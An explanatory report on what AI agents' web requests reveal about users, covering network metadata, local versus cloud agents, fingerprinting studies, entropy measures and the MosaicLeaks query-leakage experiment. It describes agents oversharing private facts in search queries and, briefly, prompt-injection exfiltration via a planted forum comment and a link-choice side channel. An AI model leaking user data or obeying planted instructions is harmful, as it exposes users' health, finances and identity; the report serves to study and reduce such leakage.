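# What an AI agent's web requests reveal about its users and their tasks

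## What a web request contains and who can see it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, what to search, open, click or type to complete a task that a user has set. People use agents to compare prices, book restaurants, read up on an illness or fill in forms. Agents do this through web requests, which consist of search queries, page visits and form entries, each with some technical data that the sending software attaches. The requests pass through the equipment of several companies and end up at several more. Any party that sees some of them is an observer, a term that implies no wrongdoing. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) counts even the ordinary recipient of a message as an observer, and keeps "eavesdropper" for someone who listens in without permission. Most observers see only a fragment of what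 an agent sends, but they can often still work out what the user asked for and something about who the user is.

### From an instruction to a stream of requests

Browser agents operate a web browser much as a person would, and all run some version of the loop described in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025). Software describes the current page to the model, which replies with an action, such as entering text in a box or following a link. The browser carries out the action, and the loop either stops or repeats with whatever page is now open.

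Research agents, which answer a question by reading many sources, do more planning. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent breaks the user's question into smaller queries, sends them to a search service built for programs, such as Tavily, condenses the results into notes, and searches again if the notes aren't enough. In the paper's experiments, agents visited between 70 and 140 different sites per question, far more than most people would open.

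Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, read the source code of four agents. In all four, the text of a retrieved page goes back into the model's context, the working text from which the model picks its next step, alongside the user's instruction, the earlier conversation and any stored memory. This matters for privacy because the next request depends on all of it. If a clinic's page mentions an age limit and the user is near that limit, the agent's next search may well be about age limits, and the search provider can infer that the user is close to one.

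Browsers prevent one site's scripts from reading another site's protected data (the same-origin policy), but an agent's context doesn't separate information by site. *AgentTell* (2026) uses the motivating example of an agent that learns of its user's trade-union role on one site, then registers the user for an event on another. The event form offers registration through the union or without any organisation. If the agent picks the union, the organisers learn of the user's membership, even though no script read data across the two sites.

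### The running example

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an IVF clinic near Leeds that treats patients over 40 for under £5,000. The instruction contains a location, an age, a budget and a health matter, all of which the user might prefer to keep from strangers. The table shows an invented but plausible course of events. Its last two columns list what somebody could learn from the whole request and what they could learn from the site's name alone.

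| Step | What the agent does | Facts in the whole request | Facts in the site name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches "IVF clinics near Leeds" | health, place | none |
| 2 | Opens the fertility regulator's clinic directory, filtered to Leeds | health, place | health |
| 3 | Opens the IVF price page of a clinic with Leeds in its name | health, place, a hint of budget | health, place |
| 4 | Searches "IVF age limit Yorkshire clinics over 40" | health, place, age | none |
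| 5 | Opens a thread about treatment after 40 on a fertility forum | health, age | health |
| 6 | Searches "IVF over 40 total cost under £5,000 Leeds" | health, place, age, budget | none |
| 7 | Opens a second Leeds clinic's page on payment plans | health, place, budget | health, place |

Step 6 nearly repeats the user's instruction, so the search provider can learn the task from that one line. The site names reveal much less. None of them gives the age or the budget, and the regulator's directory by itself would fit a nurse, a journalist or a student. But a journalist is a less likely explanation when visits to a directory of fertility clinics, two clinics in Leeds and a fertility forum come within a few minutes of each other. This is the mosaic effect, in which items that are harmless on their own reveal something private when somebody combines them. Jeong and colleagues motivate their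 work with nearly the same case, a user whose agent visits clinics, support forums and medical sites on a question of reproductive health.

### One request, step by step

In step 3, the agent visits the clinic's price page. If its browser runs on the user's own laptop, the laptop must first convert the clinic's name into an IP address, the number computers use to reach one another. It does this through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) explains that the laptop sends its query to a recursive resolver, a server that in most homes belongs to the internet access provider. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries the root servers, then the servers for the name's ending, then the clinic's own name servers, and returns the result. The resolver receives both parts of the query that matter for privacy, the clinic's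 name and the laptop's IP address. The servers further up usually see the resolver's address instead of the laptop's.

The clinic's name and IP address are public, but that doesn't mean a particular laptop's lookup of them should be. Wicinski compares the lookup to a visit to the Alcoholics Anonymous website, which should be private even though the site is public. In 2021 almost all lookups were still unencrypted. Encrypted lookups, which hide the query from the network between the laptop and the resolver but not from the resolver, were becoming more common.

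A browser also looks up domain names that the agent didn't choose. One page can load images, style sheets and scripts from dozens of other domains, and browsers sometimes look up the domains in a page's links before anyone clicks them. A clinic's domain can therefore appear in the resolver's records even if the agent never opened its site.

Once the laptop has the number, it opens a connection and sets up encryption through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "s" in https. The two machines first exchange a few messages, called the handshake, to agree on keys. The current version, TLS 1.3, encrypts most of the handshake, including the certificate with which the server proves its identity. It does not encrypt the laptop's first message, the ClientHello, which normally contains the site's name in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The field tells the server which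 site the visitor wants, since one machine often hosts many. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes the SNI as perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted.

The ClientHello, the message that opens a secure connection, normally reveals the name of the site being visited. In March 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a way to encrypt it. Someone watching the network can then see which hosting company a computer has contacted, but not which of that company's sites. The method works only for sites that publish the necessary key. Even then, an unencrypted DNS lookup can reveal the site's name, as can a server address used by only one site.

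The laptop now sends the request itself, and TLS encrypts all of it. The request starts with the page's address, which consists of a path (such as /prices/ivf-over-40) and sometimes a query string, the part after a question mark, where search engines commonly put the search terms. The headers come next and include the browser's description of itself, the user's preferred languages, the referrer (the page the visitor came from) and cookies (identifiers that a site stored on an earlier visit to recognise the browser). A request that submits a form may also have a body containing the typed entries. *HTTP Semantics*, the IETF's standard for these messages, advises against putting anything sensitive in the address, because software may log it or display it where third parties can see it. The IETF also warns that a list of preferred languages can correlate strongly with a user's ethnic group.

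The site's operator decrypts everything the site receives and can record much of it. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test website to study visiting agents. Its server logged the IP address, time, TLS settings and headers of every visit, while a script in the page recorded clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movements to the millisecond. A shop or clinic could do the same with ordinary analytics software.

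For somebody who watches only the network, then, encryption hides the words of a search, the path, the headers and cookies, the form entries and the page that comes back. It leaves visible the IP addresses at both ends, normally the site's name, the order and time of the connections, and roughly how much data went each way. This is metadata, data about a communication as opposed to its content, and Cooper and colleagues give the name traffic analysis to the business of drawing conclusions from it, "even if flows are encrypted". The watcher's list of names may have gaps. Many sites sit behind content delivery networks, companies that serve pages on behalf of thousands of sites at once and so mask some of the names. Jeong and colleagues allow for this by also considering observers who can see only 80 or 60 per cent of the sites. (A content delivery network usually decrypts the traffic in order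 to serve it, which makes it an observer too, and a well-placed one.)

### Local agents, cloud-run agents and who sees what

All of this assumed a local agent, whose requests leave from the user's laptop. A cloud-run agent's requests leave from its provider's servers, and the same seven steps look quite different to almost everyone who can see them.

The two words describe only where the requests come from, not where the model runs. Ukani and colleagues note that the browser and the model can each sit on the user's machine or on remote servers. Among the eight products they examined in 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Google's Project Mariner and Browserbase Director used a browser in the cloud. Perplexity's Comet and Amazon's Nova Act ran on the user's machine, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome was an extension in the user's existing browser, and Browser Use came in both forms. One company may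 offer both kinds. In July, Darth Sahara (2026) reported on the Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI закрыла браузер Atlas, но перенесла ИИ-функции ChatGPT в Chrome*, that OpenAI had closed its own browser, Atlas, and kept the agent in a Chrome extension and the ChatGPT app. In August, Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, tried an OpenAI cloud browser that can work on sites behind a login. Users may not always know which kind they are using.

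The table lists the main observers. A tracker is a third party, typically an advertising or analytics company, whose code many sites embed in their pages. A proxy is a server that passes requests on, so the destination sees the proxy's IP address instead of the sender's.

| Observer | With a local agent | With a cloud-run agent |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator (access provider, employer, café Wi-Fi) | The user's connection; site names, their order, times and data volumes | Only the user's connection to the agent provider, with times and data volumes |
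| Search provider | Every query in full; the user's IP address, or the account that pays for the search service | Every query in full; the agent provider's IP address or account |
| Destination site | Page addresses, headers, cookies, form entries and clicks on that site; the user's IP address | The same, but with the agent provider's IP address and sometimes a signature that names the product |
| Embedded tracker | A request from each page that loads its code, usually with the name of the site; its own cookies; the user's IP address | The same, from the agent provider's IP address; joining up visits depends largely on whether the cloud browser keeps cookies |
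| Proxy | The user's IP address, site names, times and data volumes | A proxy on the user's side: a connection to the agent provider. A proxy on the provider's side: the sites, without the user |
| Agent provider | The task and the pages, if the model runs on its servers; little or nothing, if the model runs on the user's machine | The task, the account, every request and every page |

People often choose a local agent for privacy, and it can help keep their activity private from the agent provider if the model is also local. But Jeong and colleagues note that local deployment exposes browsing to the network operator in a way that server-side agents do not (first row). In the IVF example, the access provider of someone using a local agent sees the names of the regulator, the forum and both clinics, and it already has the subscriber's name and street. With a cloud-run agent, it sees only a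 connection to the agent provider and some data volumes. Even so, Kang and colleagues mention earlier work, AgentPrint, that identifies agents from the timing and volume of the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent.

A cloud-run agent identifies itself to the destination site but hides the user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser cryptographically signs its outgoing requests so that a site can verify where they came from. In August 2025, the developer Simon Willison found that a ChatGPT agent's request identified the browser as plain Chrome but also included a header that named ChatGPT. OpenAI tells network administrators that its published IP ranges identify a network that it operates, "not a specific user or workspace".

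One company can also fill more than one row of the table. OpenAI runs its own crawler to supply ChatGPT's search features, so the agent provider may also be the search provider. Trackers depend on a browser that loads embedded code, so an agent that fetches only the text of a page never contacts them, and the tracker's row does not apply.

### Required disclosure, oversharing and exfiltration

When private facts leave with an agent's requests, three quite different things may have happened.

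A task may require an agent to reveal something about its user. For example, searching the web for an IVF clinic tells a search provider or directory that someone is looking for IVF. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls such facts task-relevant. In its example, a user wants affordable glucose test strips from Amazon, and the emails and chats that the agent can read show that the user has type 2 diabetes, is divorced and has an income of $1,000 a month. The agent needs to reveal the diabetes and the choice of shop to complete the task but, according to the paper, not the divorce or the income.

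Oversharing occurs when an agent discloses information its task did not need, without any attack. An agent that types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into a shop's search box overshares, and so does one that types only "glucose test strips" and then clicks on a filter for divorce party supplies. In both cases the observer is a shop that only keeps logs. In the IVF case, the agent would overshare if it read the user's calendar and added the name of an employer to a search.

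The boundary between these two is not always clear. The user with $1,000 a month did ask for affordable strips, so the income seems somewhat relevant to the task. Likewise, the £5,000 in the IVF example is plainly relevant to the choice of clinic. But the agent could search for IVF clinics near Leeds, read their price pages and compare the prices with the budget itself. It may need a fact to do the task without needing to send it to anyone. Roh and colleagues borrow the principle of contextual integrity, under which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. By that standard, the agent may properly enter the user's age in the clinic's enquiry form but not send it to an advertising tracker on the same page. Step 6, which puts the age and budget in the search box, then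 looks like oversharing, even though every word of it comes from the user's instruction.

In exfiltration, an attacker induces the agent to send out private data, usually through prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page that the model mistakes for an instruction. For example, an attacker might post a comment on the fertility forum instructing agents to open a link with their user's email address attached. Liang and colleagues list web address parameters, request bodies and emails as the typical channels for stolen data. Ukani and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations in which injected text got agents to give up files, cookies and credentials. Detecting planted instructions does not protect against what the searches in the IVF table reveal, because those searches did not result from prompt injection.

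In one attack, Liang and colleagues plant a link that leads the agent to a page of references, each on a different subject, and watch which one it opens. No private fact appears in an outgoing field, so a filter that inspects content has nothing to detect. They treat this as distinct from exfiltration, which seems right, since it is closer to ordinary observation, except that the attacker has arranged the choices.

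### What is the task, who is the user, which agent is this

Observers also differ in what they want to know. Some attempt task inference, which means working out what the user asked. Jeong and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the reconstructed question would serve the same purpose as the original, even if the wording differs.

An observer may infer a user's traits, such as gender, religion or political leaning, without knowing the person's name. An observer may also link two requests or sessions to the same user, again without a name, or identify the user outright. Linking tends to make the other two easier, since a trait that one session barely suggests can become fairly clear over a dozen.

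Attribution means identifying which agent product sent a request. Kang and colleagues studied it to help websites control automated copying of their content, and they distinguish it from older techniques that recognise individual people by their typing or mouse movements. Their method separated six agents from one another, from human visitors and from conventional crawlers.

An observer can have a full answer to one of these questions and none to the others. If ChatGPT's cloud browser opens the Leeds clinic's price page, the clinic can verify the product from the signature and guess that somebody wants to know what IVF costs there, but it does not know who. When an agent runs locally, the user's access provider knows the subscriber's identity but has to infer the task from site names.

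Identifying the agent can also help identify its user. Users are protected by the size of their anonymity set, the group of people an observer cannot tell apart, and recognising the agent can shrink that group. If only one employee on an office network uses an unusual agent, recognising the agent identifies the employee. A login identifies the user to the site directly. If the cloud browser signs in to the user's account with the clinic, the clinic knows the patient by name, whatever IP address the request came from.

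## How leakage is measured

Each fact an observer learns about the sender of a request shrinks the user's anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent it. Researchers measure this reduction in bits. One bit halves the set, and ten bits cut it to about a thousandth of its size. Learning a fact that previously had probability p yields −log₂ p bits, so a fact that holds for one user in eight yields 3 bits, and a fact the observer already knew yields none.

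Identifying one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits of information, because 2³³ is slightly more than 8 billion. Suppose an agent's searches show that its user lives in a particular city of 500,000 people. One person in 16,000 lives there, so an observer gains log₂ 16,000, or about 14 bits. The observer needs about 19 more bits to identify the user among the city's residents.

An observer needs 33 bits to identify a user only if that user could be anyone in the world. An employer watching an office network with 200 staff needs fewer than 8, and learning the user's city provides almost none of them, since nearly all the staff live there.

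### Entropy and mutual information

A browser set to Faroese reveals much more about its user than one set to English. Entropy is the average number of bits a trait reveals over all users: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over every value the trait can take. *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) introduced entropy as a measure of how easily websites can track browsers, and most later studies have used it.

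According to *Statistical anonymity* (2022), a paper on estimating re-identification risk, entropy can be converted into a crowd size only if all the values are about equally common. In that case, 10 bits among a million users would put each user in a crowd of about a thousand. Suppose instead that half of 2²⁰ users (a little over a million) have identical browsers and each of the others has a unique one. The entropy is 10.5 bits, which would suggest crowds of about 700, but half the users are in a crowd of 524,288 and the others are each alone.

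Berke, Bacis and Syed (2026), in *An Improved Entropy Measure for Web Browser Fingerprinting Risk*, propose measuring the chance that two randomly chosen users have different values, which is a version of Tsallis entropy. This is easier to interpret than ordinary entropy, and they prove that a modest sample is enough to estimate it, whereas ordinary entropy tends to rise as a bigger sample turns up rarer values. The new measure is still an average, so its value of 75% in the example doesn't show that half the users are completely exposed.

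Entropy measures how varied the users are, while mutual information measures how much an observer learns from a request on average. Mutual information is the observer's uncertainty about the user or task before seeing the request, minus the uncertainty that remains afterward, averaged over all possible requests: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where X is what the observer wants to know and Y is what the observer sees.

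Suppose an agent is equally likely to be looking for an IVF clinic, a dentist, a used car or a holiday, so an observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the task. The observer can see only whether the agent opens a health directory, which it always does for the clinic and the dentist and never for the car and the holiday. Either way, two equally likely tasks remain. The observer's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information between the task and the observation is 1 bit. If the agent opened the directory for every task, the mutual information would be zero.

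### Why bits do not simply add up

Suppose the city of 500,000 is in Finland, and the agent's browser also gives Finnish as its preferred language. If 90% of the city's residents prefer Finnish, the language adds only 0.15 bits to the 14 bits for the city, and 450,000 people remain. If 5 million people in the world prefer Finnish, the language on its own gives 10.6 bits, but adding these to the 14 bits would wrongly leave about 300 people.

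The correct rule is to count each new fact by its probability given what the observer already knows. Eckersley applied this rule to browsers, where many traits go together. In *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (2024), Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues give the example of a browser's language setting and keyboard layout. They measured settings like these in millions of ordinary Chrome browsers, added up the separate entropies, and subtracted the mutual information between pairs of settings they expected to be related. The result is an upper limit because the subtraction always misses some of the overlap between settings.

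Adding up the entropies of separate traits can greatly overstate how much they reveal together. Berke and colleagues examined 13 browser traits of 8,400 users in the United States. The entropies of the individual traits add up to 33.5 bits, which would seem enough to single out anyone on Earth. Measured together, the traits had an entropy of 12.1 bits, and 60.2% of the users had a combination that nobody else in the sample had. The 12.1 is probably too low for the general population, because the entropy measured in a sample of 8,400 cannot exceed 13.0 bits even if every browser is different. Even so, the 33.5 is not a usable estimate.

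### A unique browser and a sensitive fact

Bits can measure how close an observer is to identifying the user or how much the observer has learned about a private matter, and an observer can have a lot of one kind of information and none of the other. If a browser has a unique collection of fonts, a tracker can recognise it on every site that carries the tracker's code, but the fonts reveal nothing private. When a cloud-run agent opens a clinic's site, the clinic learns what somebody wants but not who they are. The danger grows when one observer has both kinds of information, because it can use the browser's fingerprint to link the private matter to everything else that browser does.

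A large anonymity set doesn't hide a fact that is true of everyone in it. Even if a fertility clinic cannot tell 500 visitors to its website apart, it still knows that all 500 looked up fertility treatment.

Mutual information can also make a serious leak look trivial, because it is an average. Suppose one user in 100 is seeking fertility treatment. Guessing "no" for any particular user is nearly always right, so the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. An observer who learned the truth about every user would gain that much per user on average, but 6.6 bits for each user who is seeking treatment. A report of average leakage should therefore include the worst case as well.

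Bits also work better for a list of possible answers than for free text, so Jeong and colleagues graded their reconstructions of users' questions with OBELS, a score built for that purpose.

### What studies of people found

Eckersley, of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, set up a website where visitors could test how recognisable their browsers were. In less than three weeks in early 2010, it collected eight traits from each of 470,161 browsers, including the time zone, the screen size and the lists of installed fonts and plug-ins. The combination of traits was unique within the sample for 83.6% of browsers, and the distribution of combinations had an entropy of at least 18.1 bits. Many visitors had heard of the test through technology sites, and Eckersley thought the sample too skewed towards technical and privacy-conscious people to support an estimate for the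 whole world.

The figure reflects the browsers of its time. The two most revealing traits were plug-ins and fonts, and the test read the fonts through Flash or Java. Browser makers have since dropped support for most plug-ins and removed detail from the line of text that identifies the browser. Berke and colleagues put the entropy of that line at 10.0 bits in Eckersley's data and 4.6 bits in their own, although some of the drop comes from their much smaller sample.

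*Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) analysed 2,067,942 fingerprints from one of the 15 most popular French websites and found that only 33.6% were unique. This share was lower than in earlier studies partly because the site's visitors had not come to have their browsers tested, and partly, according to Gómez-Boix and colleagues, because plug-ins had disappeared from desktop browsers. They warned that the other two thirds were not very safe, because a change in one or two features would probably make such a fingerprint unique.

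Bacis and colleagues mention a later study that collected 216 traits instead of 17 on the same French site and again found 81% of fingerprints unique. The share of browsers that are unique depends on how many traits the site collects.

*Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace* (Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc, 2012) used a demonstration website that detected which other sites a visitor's browser had been to. Of 368,284 visitors, 69% had a unique history, as did 97% of those with at least four detected sites.

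Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), researchers at Mozilla, repeated the work with better data in *Replication*. They drew 48,919 distinct browsing profiles from two weeks of browsing by about 52,000 Firefox users, and 99% of the profiles were unique. A unique profile is one that nobody else in the sample has. An observer can recognise its owner later only if the owner's next profile resembles it. When the researchers tried to match people from one week to the next, they succeeded about half the time in a group of 19,263. Input's *You can be identified by your browsing habits*, a news article on the study, wrongly reported that they had identified 48,919 people.

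Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025), in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, tested this kind of matching on a much larger scale. They used 25 months of data, up to February 2021, from an Internet Explorer security toolbar in Japan with about 150,000 daily users. They asked whether a tracker that can no longer follow somebody, because a cookie expires or an IP address changes, could find the same person again from the sites visited. For each user and day, they counted visits to each of the 10,000 most popular sites, giving less weight to sites that everybody uses. They trained a neural network on the days before a cut-off date. Given a single day of browsing from after that date, the network ranked all the users by how likely each was to be the person browsing.

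Among 150,000 users, the network could rule out 141,930 on average. In more than 55% of the sessions, the right user was among its first ten guesses. Narrowing 150,000 people to ten takes about 14 bits, as many as the city in the example provides. In tests on smaller groups, users lost 78 to 85% of their anonymity within the first five requests, which took 15 to 60 seconds.

These results probably make the attack look somewhat more effective than it would be in practice. Everybody in the test had an earlier record for the network to match, whereas a real tracker would also encounter people it had no record of. It also would not know whether the right person ranked fifth or five-thousandth. Still, the result held on two other datasets, from universities in Germany and Italy.

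### Do the figures carry over to agents?

None of these studies included AI agents, and their figures rest on premises that agents may break.

The browser studies treat each browser as a stand-in for one person. That is reasonable for a local agent working inside its user's own browser, but not for a cloud-run agent whose provider starts the same browser for thousands of customers. The closest parallel in the human data is a workplace where every computer has the same software, and Eckersley found such machines fairly resistant to his fingerprinting method. Kang and colleagues found that fingerprints can show which product is visiting, but this is attribution, which identifies the product rather than the user. If one person in 1,000 uses the product, recognising it gives about 10 bits of information about the user, and further traits that all its browsers share add none. Sharing the same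 browser setup stops protecting users once they sign in to the site, and it protects them less if the provider keeps a separate set of cookies for each customer.

The browsing-history studies rely on people's habits. People return to the same newspapers, shops and hobby forums, and Crichton and colleagues found that regular visits to unusual sites were among the strongest clues to a person's identity. An agent instead chooses sites in response to a prompt. Two strangers who ask for an IVF clinic near Leeds will probably send their agents to many of the same sites, and if one of them asks about boilers the next day, that agent will visit entirely different ones. An agent's list of sites should therefore be less useful than a person's for telling whether two sessions belong to the same user, but more useful for telling what the user asked. The difference would shrink for users who keep asking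 about the same illness, town or narrow profession.

Agents also visit far more sites for each task than people do. In the Japanese data, people who made more requests became easier to recognise, while people who visited a wider range of sites became harder to recognise, apparently because the variety masked their habits. An agent that opens 100 sites does both, but its sites all concern one question, so their variety hides that question much less than a person's mixture of news, football and banking would. The hundredth site also reveals less than the first, because an observer who has already seen visits to two fertility clinics in Leeds learns very little from a third.

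An agent's speed may also make leakage seem greater than it is. People lost most of their anonymity within five requests only because the tracker already knew their habits. An agent can make five requests in a few seconds, but an observer with no record of the user's earlier tasks has nothing to match them against.

### False alarms

Many privacy attacks are essentially detectors for a particular person or kind of task, and a detector that sounds accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a network operator wants to find the one user in 10,000 whose agent is working on a certain task. Its detector flags 95% of such users and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Among 10,000 users, it will probably flag the right one along with about 100 others, so the share of correct alarms is 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99), or 0.94%.

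The same detector does much better where its target is more common:

| Users with the task | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Experimenters who test a detector on equal numbers of targets and non-targets are reporting the top row. In *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication*, Andriamilanto, Allard and colleagues (2020) devised a way to decide whether two browser fingerprints came from the same browser. It was wrong only 0.61% of the time when tested on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. Crichton and colleagues calculated that if a tracker applied it to 25,000 users, where almost all pairs are non-matching, it would produce 78 false matches for every true one.

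An alarm from the 95% detector multiplies the odds by 95, which is 6.6 bits of information, and finding one user in 10,000 takes 13.3 bits. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the chance of being right to 47%, and a third to 99%. Independent alarms are hard to get from an agent's traffic. Three suspicious site names from one session may all come from a single misleading search result, so they are weaker evidence than three alarms on separate days.

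An observer can also reduce false alarms by first narrowing the set of users. If the network operator looks only at users whose agents have opened a fertility forum, the share with the task may rise from one in 10,000 to one in ten, and nine out of ten alarms will then be correct. Crichton and colleagues estimated how much this approach helps with tracking, using browsing behaviour to shorten the list of candidates before comparing browser fingerprints. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a method finds most of the true matches and raises few false ones. For 25,000 users, fingerprints alone scored 0.025, and the combination scored about 0.81. They calculated the second figure from two separate studies, assuming that people's browser settings are unrelated to the sites they visit.

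The accuracy an observer needs depends on how the guesses are used. Advertisers can tolerate many wrong guesses, since showing someone an irrelevant advertisement costs little. But if an employer or the police act on the alarms in the one-in-10,000 case, about 100 people come under suspicion for something one person did.

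## Search queries

Search queries come closer than any other request to repeating what the user asked, and the search provider receives them in full. (Text that an agent types into a shop's own search box goes to the shop instead.)

### How a prompt becomes queries

Agents seldom use a user's prompt verbatim as a search query. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT about new cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on certain immune cells. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". CHS-114 is an experimental drug that the researcher never mentioned. ChatGPT found the name in the first results. Anyone who sees both queries can see that the search narrowed from a field to a single drug. The second query may go to a different search provider, in which case neither provider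 sees both.

One prompt can produce many queries. ChatGPT's web page stores a record of its searches in the user's browser, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) used that record to study how ChatGPT searches. ChatGPT sent several batches of queries and opened only a small share of the links they returned. The search provider therefore sees lines of inquiry that website operators don't, because the agent dropped them before opening a page.

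A search query can include information that wasn't in the user's prompt. Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to use its memory, the facts it stores about a user from earlier chats, when it writes a query (Search Engine Land, *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search*). B2B News (2025) gives the example of a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants they might like. ChatGPT may search for "Good vegan restaurants in San Francisco", which gives the search provider a diet and a city that weren't in the prompt. OpenAI also estimates a user's general location from their IP address and may pass it to search providers.

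Search queries can also reveal information from private data. If an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot who their manager is and what public information exists about that person, Copilot finds the name in the company's data and then, according to Microsoft, sends it to the Bing search engine. Microsoft warns that queries from Copilot Chat, a related product, may include terms from uploaded files or from a page open in the Edge browser. Elsewhere, Microsoft says that queries do not include uploaded files. Both statements can be true, since a query can contain a sensitive phrase from a file without containing the whole file.

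### Why facts from one step enter the next query

In the IVF example, the agent's first search used only the place. The agent added the age in step 4 and the budget in step 6, each after a page had made that fact relevant, because specific queries find better results.

Suppose the agent can also read the user's email, which includes a hospital letter reporting a low level of AMH, a hormone that indicates how many eggs a woman has left. If a clinic's page excludes patients with low AMH from its package price, the agent's next search may well be "IVF low AMH package price Leeds". That query reveals the test result, which the user never typed, because the agent had read both the letter and the clinic's page.

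Splitting a search into shorter queries doesn't necessarily protect the user's privacy. An agent could search separately for "IVF clinics Leeds", "fertility treatment age limits" and "medical loans under £5,000", none of which reveals much alone, but a search provider that receives all three from one address within a minute can combine them. This is called the mosaic effect, a term that comes from arguments over government secrecy. American agencies have refused to release harmless-looking records, arguing that an adversary could combine them with others. The legal scholar David Pozen examined that reasoning in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005.

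Search queries can identify the person who typed them, even when the person's name has been removed. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 customers had made over three months, for researchers to use. It had replaced each customer's name with a number. Two *New York Times* reporters, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller, picked number 4417749, whose searches included landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and several people with the surname Arnold. They soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL withdrew the data, but copies had already spread. Arnold had also searched for "numb fingers" and "60 single men", and anyone who had downloaded the file could now link those searches to her.

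AI providers now remove more identifying information than AOL did. OpenAI tells business customers that the queries it sends to Bing carry no account, device or session number and no IP address, and Microsoft likewise removes anything that identifies the user or their organisation. Bing therefore apparently doesn't receive the kind of number that let the AOL reporters tie three months of searches together. This protects someone who looks up the finances of a takeover target, because the target's name reveals little about who is asking. It gives less protection when the query itself describes the person asking. Queries from a single task also arrive close together and concern one subject, so a search provider might still be able to group them, although it would have to pick them out from those of millions of other users. Someone who runs an agent with their own account at a search service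 lacks this protection, since the account ties all the queries together.

### An experiment with company secrets

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an observer can learn from an agent's queries alone. Each of its 1,001 tasks is a chain of questions in which each answer is needed to find the next. Most chains alternate between a company's internal documents and the public web, so the agent has to learn something private before it can search for something public. The internal documents belong to three invented companies, and the web is a fixed collection of pages, so every agent gets the same search results.

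The agent works through a chain one question at a time. For each question, it plans searches, chooses documents from the results, reads them, and then either answers or searches again. The adversary, a language model, receives only the web queries, in the order the agent sent them. It has no access to the company's documents, the agent's searches of those documents, or the agent's reasoning and answers. A search provider, a proxy that logs queries, or a browser extension that monitors them would be in the same position.

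Gurung and colleagues distinguish three levels of leakage:

- Research intent: the adversary works out which questions the agent was trying to answer.
- Answers to private questions: someone hands the adversary a question about the company's documents, such as how many job applications it received in a certain quarter, and the adversary answers correctly from the queries.
- Unprompted true claims: the adversary, with no questions to guide it, states a private fact about the company and gets it right.

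The unprompted claims are the most serious because a real observer would not be given the right questions. A second language model, the judge, compares the adversary's output with a list of private facts drawn from the documents. The main result is the share of runs in which at least one answer or claim fully or partly matched a private fact. Inferring the research intent does not count towards this share.

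One chain concerns Lee's Market, an invented retailer whose internal documents show that its online traffic grew 15% in 2020. The agent searches the web twice for this growth figure, which reveals what it is trying to find out. It then finds the figure in the company's files and moves on to the next question, which is about something else that reached 15%, so its third search includes "15%". No single query connects the retailer with the number, but an adversary that sees all three can guess that 15% was the answer to the first two searches, and so that Lee's Market's online traffic grew 15% in 2020.

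Some leaks in the experiment come from a single query. In another sample, the queries concern MediConn Solutions, an invented healthcare company, and the last one reveals the secret because it contains the company's name, the phrase "consultation time reduction" and the figure 15%. An agent can catch this kind of leak by checking each query before sending it, but to catch a mosaic it must also remember what it has already sent.

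### What made the agents leak more or less

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table gives its results on 344 chains about a company that the researchers kept out of its training. A chain counts as solved only if the agent answers every question in it.

| Version of the agent | Chains solved | Runs that leaked | Web queries per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
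| Untrained, told to protect privacy | 44.5% | 25.5% | 3.2 |
| Untrained, names from company files removed | 48.8% | 11.6% | 3.9 |
| Untrained, all named entities removed | 42.5% | 3.8% | 4.3 |
| Trained for success only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |
| Same, names from company files removed | 57.5% | 2.0% | 5.2 |
| Same, all named entities removed | 52.6% | 1.1% | 5.7 |

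The privacy instruction warned the agent that outsiders might see its web searches and asked it not to reveal company information in them. It reduced leaks somewhat, mainly because the agent searched less, but the agent also solved fewer chains. The instruction's effect on other models varied widely. Google's Gemma4-31B went from leaking in 9.7% of runs to 1.9%, while StepFun-3.5-Flash stayed at about 40%. Even without the instruction, Gemma4-31B solved more chains and leaked less than any other untrained model, so a capable agent does not have to leak much.

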